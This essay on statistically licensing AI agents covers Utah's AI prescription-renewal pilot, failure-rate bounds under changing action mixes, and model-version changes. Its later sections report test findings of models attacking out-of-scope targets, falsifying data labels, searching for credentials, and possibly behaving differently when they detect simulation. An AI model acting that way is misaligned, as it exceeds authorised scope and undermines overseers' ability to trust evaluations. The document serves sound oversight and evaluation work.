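| Recommended renewals | No rejections | 9% questioned by the reviewing physician | 3% questioned by both physicians |
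|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10.6% | 4.0% |

More cases would not bring the bound near 1.2 percent if the percentages stayed the same. The state could reasonably decide not to count a missing laboratory result as a failure when the renewal was safe without it, and many of the questioned cases might then no longer count as failures. It would need to write that definition down and have somebody apply it to the accepted renewals too.

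Doctronic's proposal had cited a much higher agreement rate, from a company study of 500 urgent-care cases. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of them, or all but four. The 95 percent upper bound on the mismatch rate is 1.8 percent, well below the 9 percent that physicians later questioned. The two rates measure different things, because the study covered treatment plans for new complaints and the 9 percent concerns renewals.

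The state's report of no serious safety incidents in the first three months is even weaker evidence. A physician had authorised every prescription, so the report covers only failures that the physician missed and somebody then reported.

### What reviewers could not see

Physicians judged the renewals on the information the system had gathered. In its memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls the Surescripts data a "fill record" and lists what a full medical record might add. It might show a blood test that indicates failing kidneys, a hospital's decision to stop a medicine whose prescription still looks active in the pharmacy data, or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder that a patient on an antidepressant did not mention.

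For failures of this kind, s is close to zero for the reviewing physician, the second physician and any later reviewer who sees the same file. Reviewing 250 cases, or even 25,000, would therefore not bound how often these failures occur. According to the memorandum, missing information matters most in the care of chronic disease, which is the pilot's purpose.

The office's main defence is that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memorandum proposes removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list and requiring recent blood tests before the system renews the diuretic chlorthalidone or certain blood thinners. The original list evidently included some medicines for which the missing information matters.

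The office left access to full records optional. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share them or accept a free telehealth appointment, and record the reason when patients decline. When patients share their records, a physician could decide first from the fill record and then from the full record. Counting how often the decision changes could provide useful evidence on s. Patients who share their records may differ from those who don't, so the result may not hold exactly for all patients.

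### The physicians' objections

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They argued that each refill requires a new clinical assessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected to learning of the agreement only after the system was live.

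The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that a physician reviews every refill and the programme therefore already meets the standard of care. This is a fair answer to concerns about current patients, but it doesn't support the later phases, in which prescriptions go out before a physician sees them.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected to that change from continuous to "episodic" human review. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight. According to TechTarget, Mello also warned that a vendor may be able to change its system with less scrutiny once people have accepted it.

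Officials have since set up a joint working group with the board and started an independent evaluation. Outside validation could matter a lot because the five-month figures came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state's slides list the evaluation as begun but give no results. They also show one drug removed from the list, whereas HealthDay reports two.

### Developments since the summer

In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. In October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a physician still had to approve every renewal. The agreement ran for 12 months from its signing and could be extended once by up to a year, so phase one had lasted almost all of the original term.

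Utah has extended the approach. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) describes agreements with two large health systems and plans for oversight by third-party evaluators. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) covers three company pilots announced on October 5, including a second refill service, August AI. Like the first service, August AI starts with review before the medicine reaches the patient and then moves to review afterward. HealthDay reports that August AI needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight.

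Nolla Health's acne pilot may have a stronger first stage. The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*, citing the company's agreement, reports that two physicians must approve every early prescription. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews. After the first 100 patients, physicians will review prescriptions for the next 400 weekly, after the system has sent them. They will then review at least 10 percent of prescriptions each month.

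### Blind second review

Two reviewers who each notice 60 percent of failures, independently of each other, together notice 84 percent. If neither rejects any of 299 proposals, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.2 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for one reviewer. The second reviewer lowers the bound only by noticing failures that the first misses. If 60 percent of failures are obvious and the rest can't be seen in the file, both reviewers notice the same 60 percent and the bound stays at 1.7 percent.

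The second reviewer should decide before seeing the agent's recommendation or the other reviewer's verdict. Otherwise one reviewer may defer to the other. The sample should also include randomly chosen accepted proposals, because any missed failures will be among them. Utah's second physicians saw only the questioned renewals, so their reviews could show whether their colleagues were too strict but not whether they were too lenient.

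A small sample reviewed carefully can provide more evidence than a long run of quick approvals. If reviewers spend enough time on 100 randomly chosen actions to notice 95 percent of failures, the sample provides as much evidence as 95 fully checked trials. A run of 299 approvals by someone who notices 10 percent of failures provides only as much as about 30.

### Trial running without effect

An agent can also make proposals that are hidden from the people doing the work, who carry on as before. The licensing body later compares each proposal with the person's decision and has an expert settle any differences. Because the proposals stay hidden, they cannot sway the person, and a bad one harms nobody.

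For renewals, Doctronic's system could use its usual information to draft decisions on requests that patients' own doctors are handling with full medical records. Differences between the drafts and the doctors' decisions would reveal some of the errors that the fill record doesn't show. The comparison can miss errors if the doctors approve requests without much thought, so the expert should also examine a sample of cases on which both agreed.

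The method is harder to use for an agent whose actions build on one another. If its first edit isn't applied, its second proposal responds to a project that a human has edited, so the record can't be used to see how its errors would accumulate. Running the agent through whole sessions in a separate copy of the project, without corrections, avoids this problem and also removes the help that the agent gets from rejections. A reviewer scores the result at the end.

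### Random checks after licensing

Checks made after a system is licensed measure its failures under the conditions that matter, when no one corrects its actions beforehand. But they come too late to justify the original licence, and some people will already have suffered from the failures they find. They are therefore suited to types of action where a failure does limited harm or someone can reverse it in time.

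Utah's phase two is a cautious version, because physicians review every renewal soon after it goes out. One clean renewal for each of the 1,000 patients would give a bound of 0.3 percent if reviewers notice every failure, or 0.5 percent if they notice 60 percent of them. Phase three provides much less evidence each month. If the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and physicians check 5 percent of them, 50 clean checks support a bound of only 5.8 percent. Checking 10 percent lowers that to 3 percent. Combining several months tightens the bound but delays the warning if the system gets worse.

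Physicians must check a random sample of cases, and the system must not be able to tell which cases they will check. Reviews prompted by complaints or pharmacists' questions are also useful, but they can't replace the random sample because they miss failures that nobody notices.

Later review has one advantage over approval in advance, which is that the reviewer can see what happened after the decision. A physician who checks a renewal three months later could look for a hospital admission, a new blood test or another doctor's decision to stop the medicine. A reviewer who sees only the file that the system used will miss the same kinds of errors as reviewers in phase one.

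## When the mix of actions changes

Suppose reviewers correctly found no failures in 3,000 edits that an agent made in independent sessions. The agent's failure rate in that work is then at most 0.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the team starts a different project, the agent may fail more often, even with the same model, prompts and tools, because the kinds of edit come up in different proportions.

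As with pooled action classes, the overall failure rate is an average of the rates for each kind, q_i, weighted by each kind's share of the work, p_i:

$$q = \sum_i p_i\, q_i$$

Engineers call the shares in the record the *test profile* and the shares in later use the *operational profile*. When only the mix changes, the p_i change and the q_i stay the same. The zero-failure bound applies to q under the test profile, and Bishop and Povyakalo work out how much of that bound still holds under a different profile.

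### The bound for a new mix

Let n_i be the number of clean trials of kind i. An agent gets through the whole record without a failure with probability

$$\prod_i (1-q_i)^{n_i}$$

As with the ordinary bound, the assessor rejects every combination of q_i that makes this probability smaller than α. Many combinations remain, and the bound is the highest failure rate that any of them gives under the new mix.

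Because 1−q_i is never more than e^(−q_i), every surviving combination satisfies

$$\sum_i n_i\, q_i \le \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The left-hand side is the number of failures one would expect in the record, and at 95 percent confidence it can be at most 3.0. The worst case spends this allowance where it does the most damage. One expected failure on kind i means that q_i is 1/n_i, which adds p_i/n_i to the failure rate in later use. So the whole allowance goes to the kind with the largest p_i/n_i:

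$$q \le \max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

If the mix hasn't changed, p_i/n_i equals 1/N for every kind, and the formula becomes the rule of three. In any other mix, at least one kind has a larger share than it had in the record, so the bound rises. It rises even if the work has become easier, because a record without failures contains no information about which kinds are easy.

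The formula gives a valid upper bound for any new mix if the trials are independent, each demand belongs to exactly one kind and the oracle misses no failures. It is needlessly pessimistic when the record has fewer than ln(1/α) trials of the kind that decides the result (fewer than three at 95 percent confidence, or five at 99), because it then implies a failure probability above 1 for that kind. When one kind, k, clearly dominates, the exact bound is p_k(1−α^(1/n_k)).

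Each q_i must also stay the same, so the demands *within* a kind must still resemble those in the record.

### Six trials of one kind

Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with five kinds of demand, shown here as an agent's edits. A migration script changes the structure of a database.

| Kind of edit | Clean trials | Share in the record | Share in later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
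| Tests | 540 | 18% | 18% |
| Migration scripts | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Configuration | 720 | 24% | 24% |
| Application code | 1,500 | 50% | 40% |

The bound is 0.1 percent for the recorded mix. Then the team starts moving to a new database, and migration scripts increase from one in 500 edits to about one in ten. The exact bound rises to 4.0 percent, and the simple formula gives 5.1 percent.

An agent that fails on 39 percent of migration scripts, and on nothing else, still has a 5 percent chance of getting six of them right in a row. At 200 edits a day, it would make about one bad edit a week with the old mix and about eight a day with the new one.

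The simple formula can also be read as discarding trials until the record matches the new mix. All six migration scripts are kept, but they have to make up 10.2 percent of the total, so only 59 of the 3,000 trials count. Other researchers had already suggested this approach, and Bishop and Povyakalo justify it. They also warn against an earlier formula by Ehrenberger, which multiplies ln(1/α) by the sum of p_i²/n_i. For the new mix, it gives about 0.6 percent (they print 0.2), far below the correct 4.0 percent.

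If someone foresees a rise of Δp in the share of one kind of action, the assessor needs only NΔp extra clean trials of that kind to allow for it, which here is 3,000 × 0.1 = 300. With 306 clean trials of migration scripts, the bound stays at 0.1 percent even when such scripts make up 10.2 percent of the work.

Those 300 trials protect only against a rise in the share of migration scripts. If documentation's share rose by ten points instead, to 17.8 percent of the work, it would still have only 234 trials, and the bound would be about 0.23 percent (0.22 in the paper). Adding 300 trials of each kind of action, 1,500 in all, keeps the bound at 0.1 percent for any mix in which no share has risen by more than ten points.

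A rule requiring at least five trials of each kind of demand would take fewer tests. With 50 very rare kinds, it adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed for a 0.1 percent bound at 99 percent confidence. But five extra trials in 4,600 cover a rise of only about 0.1 percentage points in how often a kind occurs. The rule allows for small errors in estimating how often rare demands occur, and would not have helped the team with the new database.

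### Testing for every possible mix

An assessor who doesn't know how the mix will change could divide the trials evenly. If each of the five kinds of action had 600 of the 3,000 trials, the bound would be no higher than 0.5 percent for any mix. With the original record, the bound would be 39 percent if the agent wrote only migration scripts. The drawback of an even division is that the bound for the expected mix would rise from 0.1 percent to 0.25 percent.

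Bishop had explored a similar idea for conventional programs in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002), describing use by which parts of the code run rather than by kinds of demand. In his example, a program has two branches of equal length, and testing runs one of them 99 percent of the time. If later use is split evenly between the branches, the bound on the failure rate rises 17-fold. If testing had been split evenly, no change in use would raise the bound.

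Bishop calls such a test profile "fair", but concedes that loops, shared subroutines and dependencies between branches make a fair profile unlikely for most real programs. The method also assumes that each fault is in one identifiable segment of code. A language model has no segment that handles only migration scripts, so an assessor of agents has to work with kinds of demand instead of segments of code.

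### Kinds that were never tested

If the record contains no trials of some kind, the agent could fail on every one without contradicting the record. The worst case then sets that kind's failure probability to 1, which uses up none of the allowance, and spends the allowance on the other kinds. With p_0 for the untested share, the bound is

$$q \le p_0 + \max_{i\,:\,n_i>0}\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

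The failure-rate bound has to include the entire share of later actions that are of an untested kind. If 2 percent of later edits are of a kind absent from the record, the 3,000 clean edits support a bound of 2.1 percent. Ten times as many clean edits of the other kinds would lower it only to 2.01 percent.

Adding a few trials of the missing kind helps much more. The next table changes only the number of migration scripts in the trials. Migration scripts again make up 10.2 percent of later use.

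| Clean migration scripts in the record | Bound on the failure rate in later use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3% |
| 6 | 4.0% |
| 30 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.3% |
| 306 | 0.1% |

### How much harm a small shift can do

A more general inequality needs no trial counts. Write p′_i for the new shares and q′ for the new failure rate. The *total variation distance* between the two mixes is

$$\delta = \tfrac12\sum_i |p'_i - p_i|$$

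This is the share of the work that has moved from one kind to another. In the migration example, it is 10 percent. The change in the failure rate is

$$q' - q = \sum_i (p'_i - p_i)\,q_i \le \delta$$

The shares that rise increase by δ in total, and no q_i can exceed 1, so they add at most δ to the sum. The shares that fall can only reduce it. A shift of 1 percent can therefore raise a failure rate from 0.1 percent to 1.1 percent, if the agent always fails on the demands that have become more common and never fails on those they replaced. An ordinary change of project is unlikely to match the agent's weaknesses so exactly, though an attacker who chooses the inputs might.

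The inequality also limits how much a longer record can help. Thirty thousand clean edits support a bound of 0.01 percent, but a 1 percent shift in the mix raises it to 1.01 percent. With only 3,000 clean edits, the bound after the same shift would be 1.1 percent, which is only slightly higher. A licence with a very low tolerance therefore needs strong evidence that the mix is stable.

For the migration scripts, the inequality gives 10.1 percent, compared with 4.0 percent from the bound that takes the six clean scripts into account. The inequality also holds when δ compares the probabilities of individual demands, so it can be used without sorting the demands into kinds, but in that case nobody can measure δ directly. At 200 edits a day, a 1 percent shift amounts to two unfamiliar edits a day, and there is a 37 percent chance that the first 100 edits contain none.

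An assessor can get a tighter bound by justifying an upper limit on q_i, the agent's failure rate on each kind of action. If no q_i exceeds 20 percent, shifting 1 percent of actions to different kinds raises the overall failure rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. A record with no failures cannot justify this limit for kinds of action it doesn't include.

### Why an agent's mix is hard to state

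The demands on a reactor's protection system come from the plant, and engineers can list the possible incidents and estimate how often each occurs. An agent produces many of its demands itself, because its next command depends on the task, the tools it finds and the results of its earlier commands.

Taneja and Weber measured how well an agent's written instructions predict what it will do. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 follow the documentation of 39 skills inside disposable containers, and recorded the 144 commands it ran. Their program sorted these commands and every code block in the documentation into action classes. Only two commands matched the documentation word for word. Another 92 were rewritten but belonged to a class that the documentation contained. The remaining 50, or 34.7 percent, belonged to a class found in none of the documentation's code blocks.

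An estimate of the agent's mix based on those instructions would have given that third of its commands a share of zero. This omission was less dangerous than it sounds, because all 50 commands fell into the general class for shell commands. Taneja and Weber found no case in which the agent's rewriting produced a more severe class than the documentation contained. However, the general class is a catch-all, so it gives little idea of what the commands did.

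The figure also comes from a narrow sample. Taneja and Weber used only documents with at least one command in a more specific class. By their estimate, these make up about 1 percent of publishers' first skills. They tested one agent, and 14 of the 39 skills account for all 50 commands. Their 95 percent interval, 27 to 43 percent, is probably too narrow because they calculated it as if the commands were independent. An earlier run gave a similar figure, 36.6 percent of 93 commands, but they did not keep the software they used for it.

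The environment can change the mix even if the instructions stay the same. A second experiment used skills whose documentation includes an action from one of the excluded classes. Seven of these skills led the agent to try Homebrew, a common installer on Apple computers, although the containers ran Linux. In one case the Homebrew installation failed, the agent worked out which system it was on, and its next step was to download code from the internet and run it. The first command might have worked on a developer's laptop.

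The mix of actions also depends on whether earlier commands take effect. In that experiment, the agent tried an action from an excluded class in 23 of 53 skills, compared with 4 of 54 in an earlier version. Taneja and Weber think this happened mainly because permitted commands actually ran the second time. When they switched execution off in a pilot, the agent used up its turns checking whether its tools worked and never reached the installation. They had also changed how they chose the skills, so they can't attribute the whole difference to execution.

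A record collected under human approval could have the same gap. If reviewers often refuse or interrupt the agent, it will rarely reach the later steps of a job, so the record will contain few of them.

### How a licence changes the work

A user who must approve every edit has little reason to hand over a long or tedious job. Once the agent can work alone, the user has more reason to delegate such jobs, so granting the licence can change the mix of actions on which it was based.

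Some evidence suggests that people use agents differently as they come to trust them. Anthropic studied millions of interactions, including use of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, and the share rises to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more often during complex tasks, so they are still watching.

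Cosmic, a software vendor, reads the study as suggesting that users also attempt more ambitious tasks as trust grows. Anthropic's text, reposted as The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), gives a more cautious explanation of the rise in automatic approval. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so part of the rise may reflect users changing that setting as they learn what the agent can do and want it to work more independently. None of these figures compares the same people's work before and after they stopped approving actions. A licence plausibly attracts harder work, but nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

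A change in the mix could have a large effect on the bound. Suppose an agent has made 600 clean edits to test files, 570 of them simple and 30 difficult. The bound for that mix is 0.5 percent. If the licence leads users to raise the share of difficult edits from 5 percent to 30 percent, the bound rises to 2.9 percent.

Longer sessions raise a similar problem. If sessions in the record lasted 20 actions and licensed sessions last 60, two thirds of the licensed actions come later in a session than any action in the record. Treating these as an untested kind of action would add 67 percentage points to the bound. That is surely too harsh, since the 21st action is often much like the 20th. But an agent accumulates notes, assumptions and half-finished changes as it works, so someone has to argue that the later actions are similar, or test full-length sessions.

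Users may also send more work of every kind, which leaves q unchanged but increases the number of failures. If the agent makes 1,000 edits a day instead of 200, a tolerance based on the daily loss has to be one-fifth as high.

### Vehicles in changing road conditions

Research on autonomous vehicles faces the same problem, because a mile on a quiet motorway and a mile in city traffic carry different risks. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) criticises methods that assign a vehicle a single accident rate. These methods count every mile equally, so they can't account for changes in the mix of conditions.

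In Popov's alternative, the assessor keeps a separate probability distribution for the accident rate in each road condition, and another for the share of driving in each. The assessor uses every new mile to update both the estimated accident rate for that mile's condition and the estimated mix of conditions.

In an invented example, five vehicles of the same type drive a combined 500 miles without an accident. The table gives the expected values before and after those miles. The overall rates in the last row are calculated from Popov's inputs.

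| Road condition | Accidents per mile, before | After | Share of driving, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66% | 0.47% | 10% | 22.8% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.22% | 10% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.12% | 40% | 24.8% |
| 4 | 0.20% | 0.19% | 30% | 17.7% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 0.21% | 10% | 12.5% |
| All | 0.23% | 0.25% | 100% | 100% |

The vehicles look safer in every condition, yet the predicted overall rate is slightly higher. They drove 127 of the 500 miles in the most dangerous condition, so the assessor now expects more such driving. If the assessor had kept the earlier mix of conditions, the overall rate would have fallen to about 0.20 percent.

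Popov compares the confidence each method gives that the accident rate is at most 0.2 percent. That confidence is 41 percent before the 500 miles. Afterward, it rises to 56 percent with a single-rate model that starts from the same prior, and falls to 36 percent with the multi-condition model.

Popov also reports 54 percent for conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) and concludes that CBI is not always conservative. That figure seems to come from misapplying CBI. The calculation places the assessor's 41 percent confidence at a failure rate of 0.1 percent, but the prior supports that much confidence only for 0.2 percent. If it is placed at 0.2 percent, as in the worst prior, the confidence stays at 41 percent. This is still higher than 36 percent, so the main criticism still holds. CBI finds the worst prior for a single, unchanging failure rate and does not protect against a rate that changes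 with the mix of actions.

The example assumes that test miles show how people will drive later, which is debatable. Popov gives the initial estimate of the mix only as much weight as 100 miles of driving, so 500 new miles outweigh it. If a developer deliberately tested the vehicles in difficult conditions, those miles would be good evidence about accident rates but no evidence about future use. Using them to update the mix would penalise the developer for testing thoroughly.

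Popov also assumes that experience in one condition has no bearing on the others, but acknowledges that this may be hard to justify because one fault can cause accidents in several conditions. The single-rate model makes the opposite assumption, which is equivalent to counting each mile as if the vehicle had driven it in every condition at once. Most systems, including software agents, probably fall between these two assumptions.

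### Shared failure rates, separate mixes

In a companion paper, *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (2025), Popov proposes estimating the accident rate in each condition from the whole fleet's data, then weighting those rates by each vehicle's own mix of conditions. In the same example, one vehicle drove 7 of its 100 miles in the worst condition and another drove 45. Their predicted chances of an accident on the next mile are about 0.19 and 0.26 percent, which makes the second vehicle's risk about a third higher, although both run the same software and neither has had an accident. The manufacturer could warn the owners of vehicles like the second without recalling the rest.

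*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) also pools the mix. Its method counts inputs of each kind across the fleet and updates one central profile, because a single vehicle sees too few of the possible inputs to update its own profile quickly. The central profile works for judging the fleet as a whole, but it would hide the vehicle that spends half its time in the worst condition.

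The vendor of a software agent could apply Popov's division of labour to its customers. All of them would contribute scored actions of each kind, and each would calculate a failure rate for its own mix. A customer that writes many migration scripts would learn that its risk is above average before suffering many failures. As with pooling across repositories, this works only if each kind of action is much the same at every customer.

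The vehicle version has not been tested on real data. Popov looked for American, British and German accident records with enough detail about driving conditions, and found none. The method also requires each vehicle to recognise the current driving conditions reliably, and it does not help in conditions that no vehicle in the fleet has met.

### What each remedy requires

Extra trials of rare kinds are the best preparation for a change that someone can foresee. The assessor needs a complete list of kinds and a limit on how far each share could rise, but need not predict the new mix exactly. If the only known limit is that no kind will exceed a share p_max, every kind requires

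$$n_i = \frac{p_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

clean trials. For five kinds and a tolerance of 0.1 percent, this comes to 7,490 trials in total if no kind will exceed half the work. With no limit at all it comes to 14,980, the same as licensing each kind separately. The trials must also be realistic. Three hundred migration scripts run on an empty test database provide little evidence about scripts for a customer's ten-year-old one.

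Reweighting the old record for the new mix requires no new trials, but the assessor needs to know the new shares and how many trials of each kind the record contains, not just the total. The new shares are uncertain at first. If the first 200 edits after a change of project include no migration scripts, their share could still be as high as 1.5 percent. With only six clean scripts in the record, that possibility alone raises the bound to about 0.6 percent. The combined confidence also drops to 90 percent, because either the estimate of the scripts' share or the estimate of their failure rate could be wrong.

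Assessors sometimes can't break a new environment down into familiar kinds but still have reason to think it is no harder than the old one. Zhao and colleagues extended CBI in 2020 to cover the same vehicle in a new environment, using the assessor's partial beliefs about how the failure rates in the two environments are related. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) combines new evidence with a weighted amount of the old record when the belief that the new environment is no worse is uncertain.

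The old record can't count in full because the new environment adds a second doubt. If an assessor is 95 percent sure that the old failure rate met the tolerance and 90 percent sure that the new environment is no worse, the two doubts can add up to 15 percent, which leaves only 85 percent confidence that the system meets the tolerance in the new environment. A longer record in the old environment reduces only the first doubt, so confidence can't be guaranteed to exceed 90 percent without evidence from the new environment.

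Restricting the licence to tested conditions avoids having to predict the mix. Vehicle developers do this by defining an *operational design domain*, the set of roads, weather and traffic for which they claim the vehicle is safe. A vehicle that leaves its domain should stop as soon as it safely can, but Popov points out that it may fail to notice that it has left or fail to stop safely. A software agent has an easier option, which is to ask for human approval.

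The restriction works only as well as the sorting program recognises untested actions. If 2 percent of requests are of untested kinds and the program lets one in ten of them through, they could add up to 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate, twice the bound supported by the 3,000 edits without a failure.

A licence can use quotas to control the proportions of the tested kinds of action, which excluding untested kinds doesn't do. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5 percent and the record contains the same six clean migration scripts. They support a share of about 1.2 percent, so at 200 edits a day the agent may write two scripts a day without approval and must ask about the rest. If a reviewer checks the rest carefully and finds no failures, they count as new trials, and after 30 clean scripts the quota rises to about ten a day.

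Quotas seem the most practical remedy when nobody can forecast an agent's future work, because the licensing body enforces the mix of actions instead of predicting it. The body still has to choose kinds of action that reflect what makes the work hard. A quota on migration scripts doesn't help if users begin sending the agent more complicated ones, and splitting the scripts into simple and complicated leaves at least one group with even fewer than six trials.

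## When the system changes, and how a licence is extended or withdrawn

Extra trials and quotas protect a licence against a change in the mix of actions, provided the agent's failure rate on each kind of action stays the same. A new model, prompt or tool can change all those rates at once. Models are also replaced quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the company had planned to launch the next version in October. An agent that makes 200 edits a day makes about 6,000 in a month. If each version were replaced after a month and had to start its record from zero, that record could support a tolerance no lower than about 1 in 2,000.

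A model's name doesn't always identify the version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's safety tests, warns that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI launched. An operator who can't lock the model to an exact version can't tell whether the system now running is the one that was licensed.

### Whether a new version inherits the old record

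The strictest rule gives a new version no credit for the old version's record, as IEC 61508 does when it pools experience only from identical versions. A developer will object that the new version is an improvement, so whatever the record showed about the old one must still hold. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao studied this problem in 2020 using conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). The analysis now has two unknown failure rates, one for each version, but Salako and Muhammad note that in such problems the worst-case prior still puts all its probability on separate points.

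Part of the developer's argument is sound. If an assessor is 90 percent sure that the old version fails on at most one edit in 10,000, and certain that the new version is no worse, the assessor can be at least 90 percent sure that the new version meets the same limit.

The assessor makes a mistake by going further and using everything believed about the old version as the prior for the new one. Suppose the old version has a 90 percent chance of being good, with one failure in 10,000 edits, and a 10 percent chance of being bad, with one in 100. The tolerance is one failure in 1,000 edits, and the target confidence is 95 percent. If this prior applied to the new version, 76 clean edits would be enough, because a version that fails once in 100 edits has a fair chance of failing within 76.

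But the new version may be better than that. It might fail on just over one edit in 1,000, where the old version would have failed on one in 100. That is a large improvement, but it still breaches the tolerance, and such a version gets through 76 edits without a failure 93 percent of the time. After 76 clean edits, the assessor is therefore only 91 percent confident that the new version meets the tolerance, and reaching 95 percent takes 830 clean edits. An assessor who is certain that the new version is better can still license it far too early.

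Assessors are seldom certain that a new version is an improvement. As with a move to a new environment, they have to add any doubt about this to the 10 percent doubt about the old version, which lowers θ, the prior confidence in the new one. The table shows how many clean trials the new version then needs for a tolerance of one in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Prior confidence θ in the new version | Clean trials needed |
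|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 85% | 1,344 |
| 90% | 80% | 1,731 |
| 50% | 40% | 3,721 |

If the assessor gives no credit for the old version's record, the zero-failure bound requires 2,995 failure-free trials. Using that record therefore reduces the number of trials needed only if the assessor is at least about two-thirds sure that the new version is no worse.

A good record for the old version also makes it harder to believe that the new version is no worse, because an old version that almost never fails is hard to match. Suppose that, before any trials, the assessor gives a 40 percent chance that both versions are good, 40 percent that only the new one is, 10 percent that both are equally bad, and 10 percent that only the old one is good. The new version is no worse in the first three cases, so the assessor is 90 percent sure of it. A long clean record then shows that the old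 version is almost certainly good. That rules out the two cases in which it is bad and leaves the first and last, at odds of four to one. Confidence that the new version is no worse drops to 80 percent, although nobody has learned anything bad about it.

### Testing the belief on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and considers it better at staying within what a user has authorised. Several tests compared the two models.

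| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks: seriously misaligned actions | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Apollo Research's simulated research task: falsified data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| AISI's simulated security tests: unrequested attacks on out-of-scope targets | 6.3% | 29.2% |

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published its result on September 28, 2026. According to the system card, AISI placed the model in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated the response to every command, so the agent could not reach any real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI tested the model before its release, with the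 classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. GPT-5.5, an even older model, made no such attack, but in a smaller set of tests. On this measure, OpenAI's models got worse both times a new one replaced the last.

AISI chose situations that were likely to provoke the behaviour, so these rates can't serve as failure rates for any licence, but they can be used to test the belief that a new version is no worse. An assessor who carried GPT-5.6 Sol's rate over to GPT-6 Astra in this setting would have been wrong by a factor of 4.6, while the same assumption about ordinary coding tasks would have been safe. The belief therefore has to be about one action class, and a developer's claim of general improvement isn't enough to support it.

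The replay of coding tasks leads to the same conclusion, even though Astra did well on it. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's tasks as serious and 73 of Sol's, too large a difference to attribute to chance if the tasks are independent. But the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. A body that licensed actions involving credentials because of the overall improvement would have relied on the wrong number. The definition of failure matters even more here, because also counting minor flags, such as those for overconfident reports, would raise Astra's rate from 0.063 percent to about 14 percent.

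AISI also changed the instructions to rule out internet access explicitly. The system card reports out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs without that wording and in 2 of 500 with it. (The 60 runs are 12 percent, well below the 29.2 percent that AISI published later, so comparing results within one round of testing is safer than comparing them across rounds.) Adding a few words to the prompt cut the rate about thirtyfold with the same model. A licensing body should therefore treat a new prompt as a new version, even when the developer considers the edit small.

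The main limitation, according to AISI, is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently because of them. If Astra attacked only when it had recognised that the targets were simulated, the results would be much weaker evidence about real use. More generally, no test done before licensing can rule out that a system, or an adversary, will act differently afterwards.

### Replaying the old tasks

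A licensing body could borrow OpenAI's replay method. For each past task, OpenAI kept the conversation up to the last turn and had each model produce a new final turn, with a simulator supplying the results of any commands. To check the realism, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol pick the real version from each pair of real and replayed versions. It picked Astra's replayed version 42.6 percent of the time. If the replays were indistinguishable from the real versions, the expected rate would be 50 percent.

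With this method, an agent with a record of 3,000 scored edits could be rerun on the same 3,000 situations in an afternoon, using its new model and without changing anyone's files. Somebody still has to score the results. If all of them are clean and the trials are independent, the new version has its own record, and the licensing body doesn't have to assume that it is no worse than the old one.

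The replay starts from a history that an earlier system produced, so it tests how the new version continues its predecessor's work, good or bad, but not how it behaves after 50 actions of its own. The tasks also have to be new to the developer. If the developer used them to find and correct failures, a replay without failures shows that the corrections worked on those tasks, but the bound no longer applies to other tasks. OpenAI has since revised its card to clarify which of its alignment evaluations it constructed after training.

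### Extending a licence in stages

A developer who can't yet show that a system's failure rate is low enough for unlimited use may be able to show that its next few hundred actions are likely to go well. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turn this into a rule for releasing a system gradually. Past safe use supports a limited amount of further use, which they call the *confidence horizon*, and if that use is also safe, the longer record supports more.

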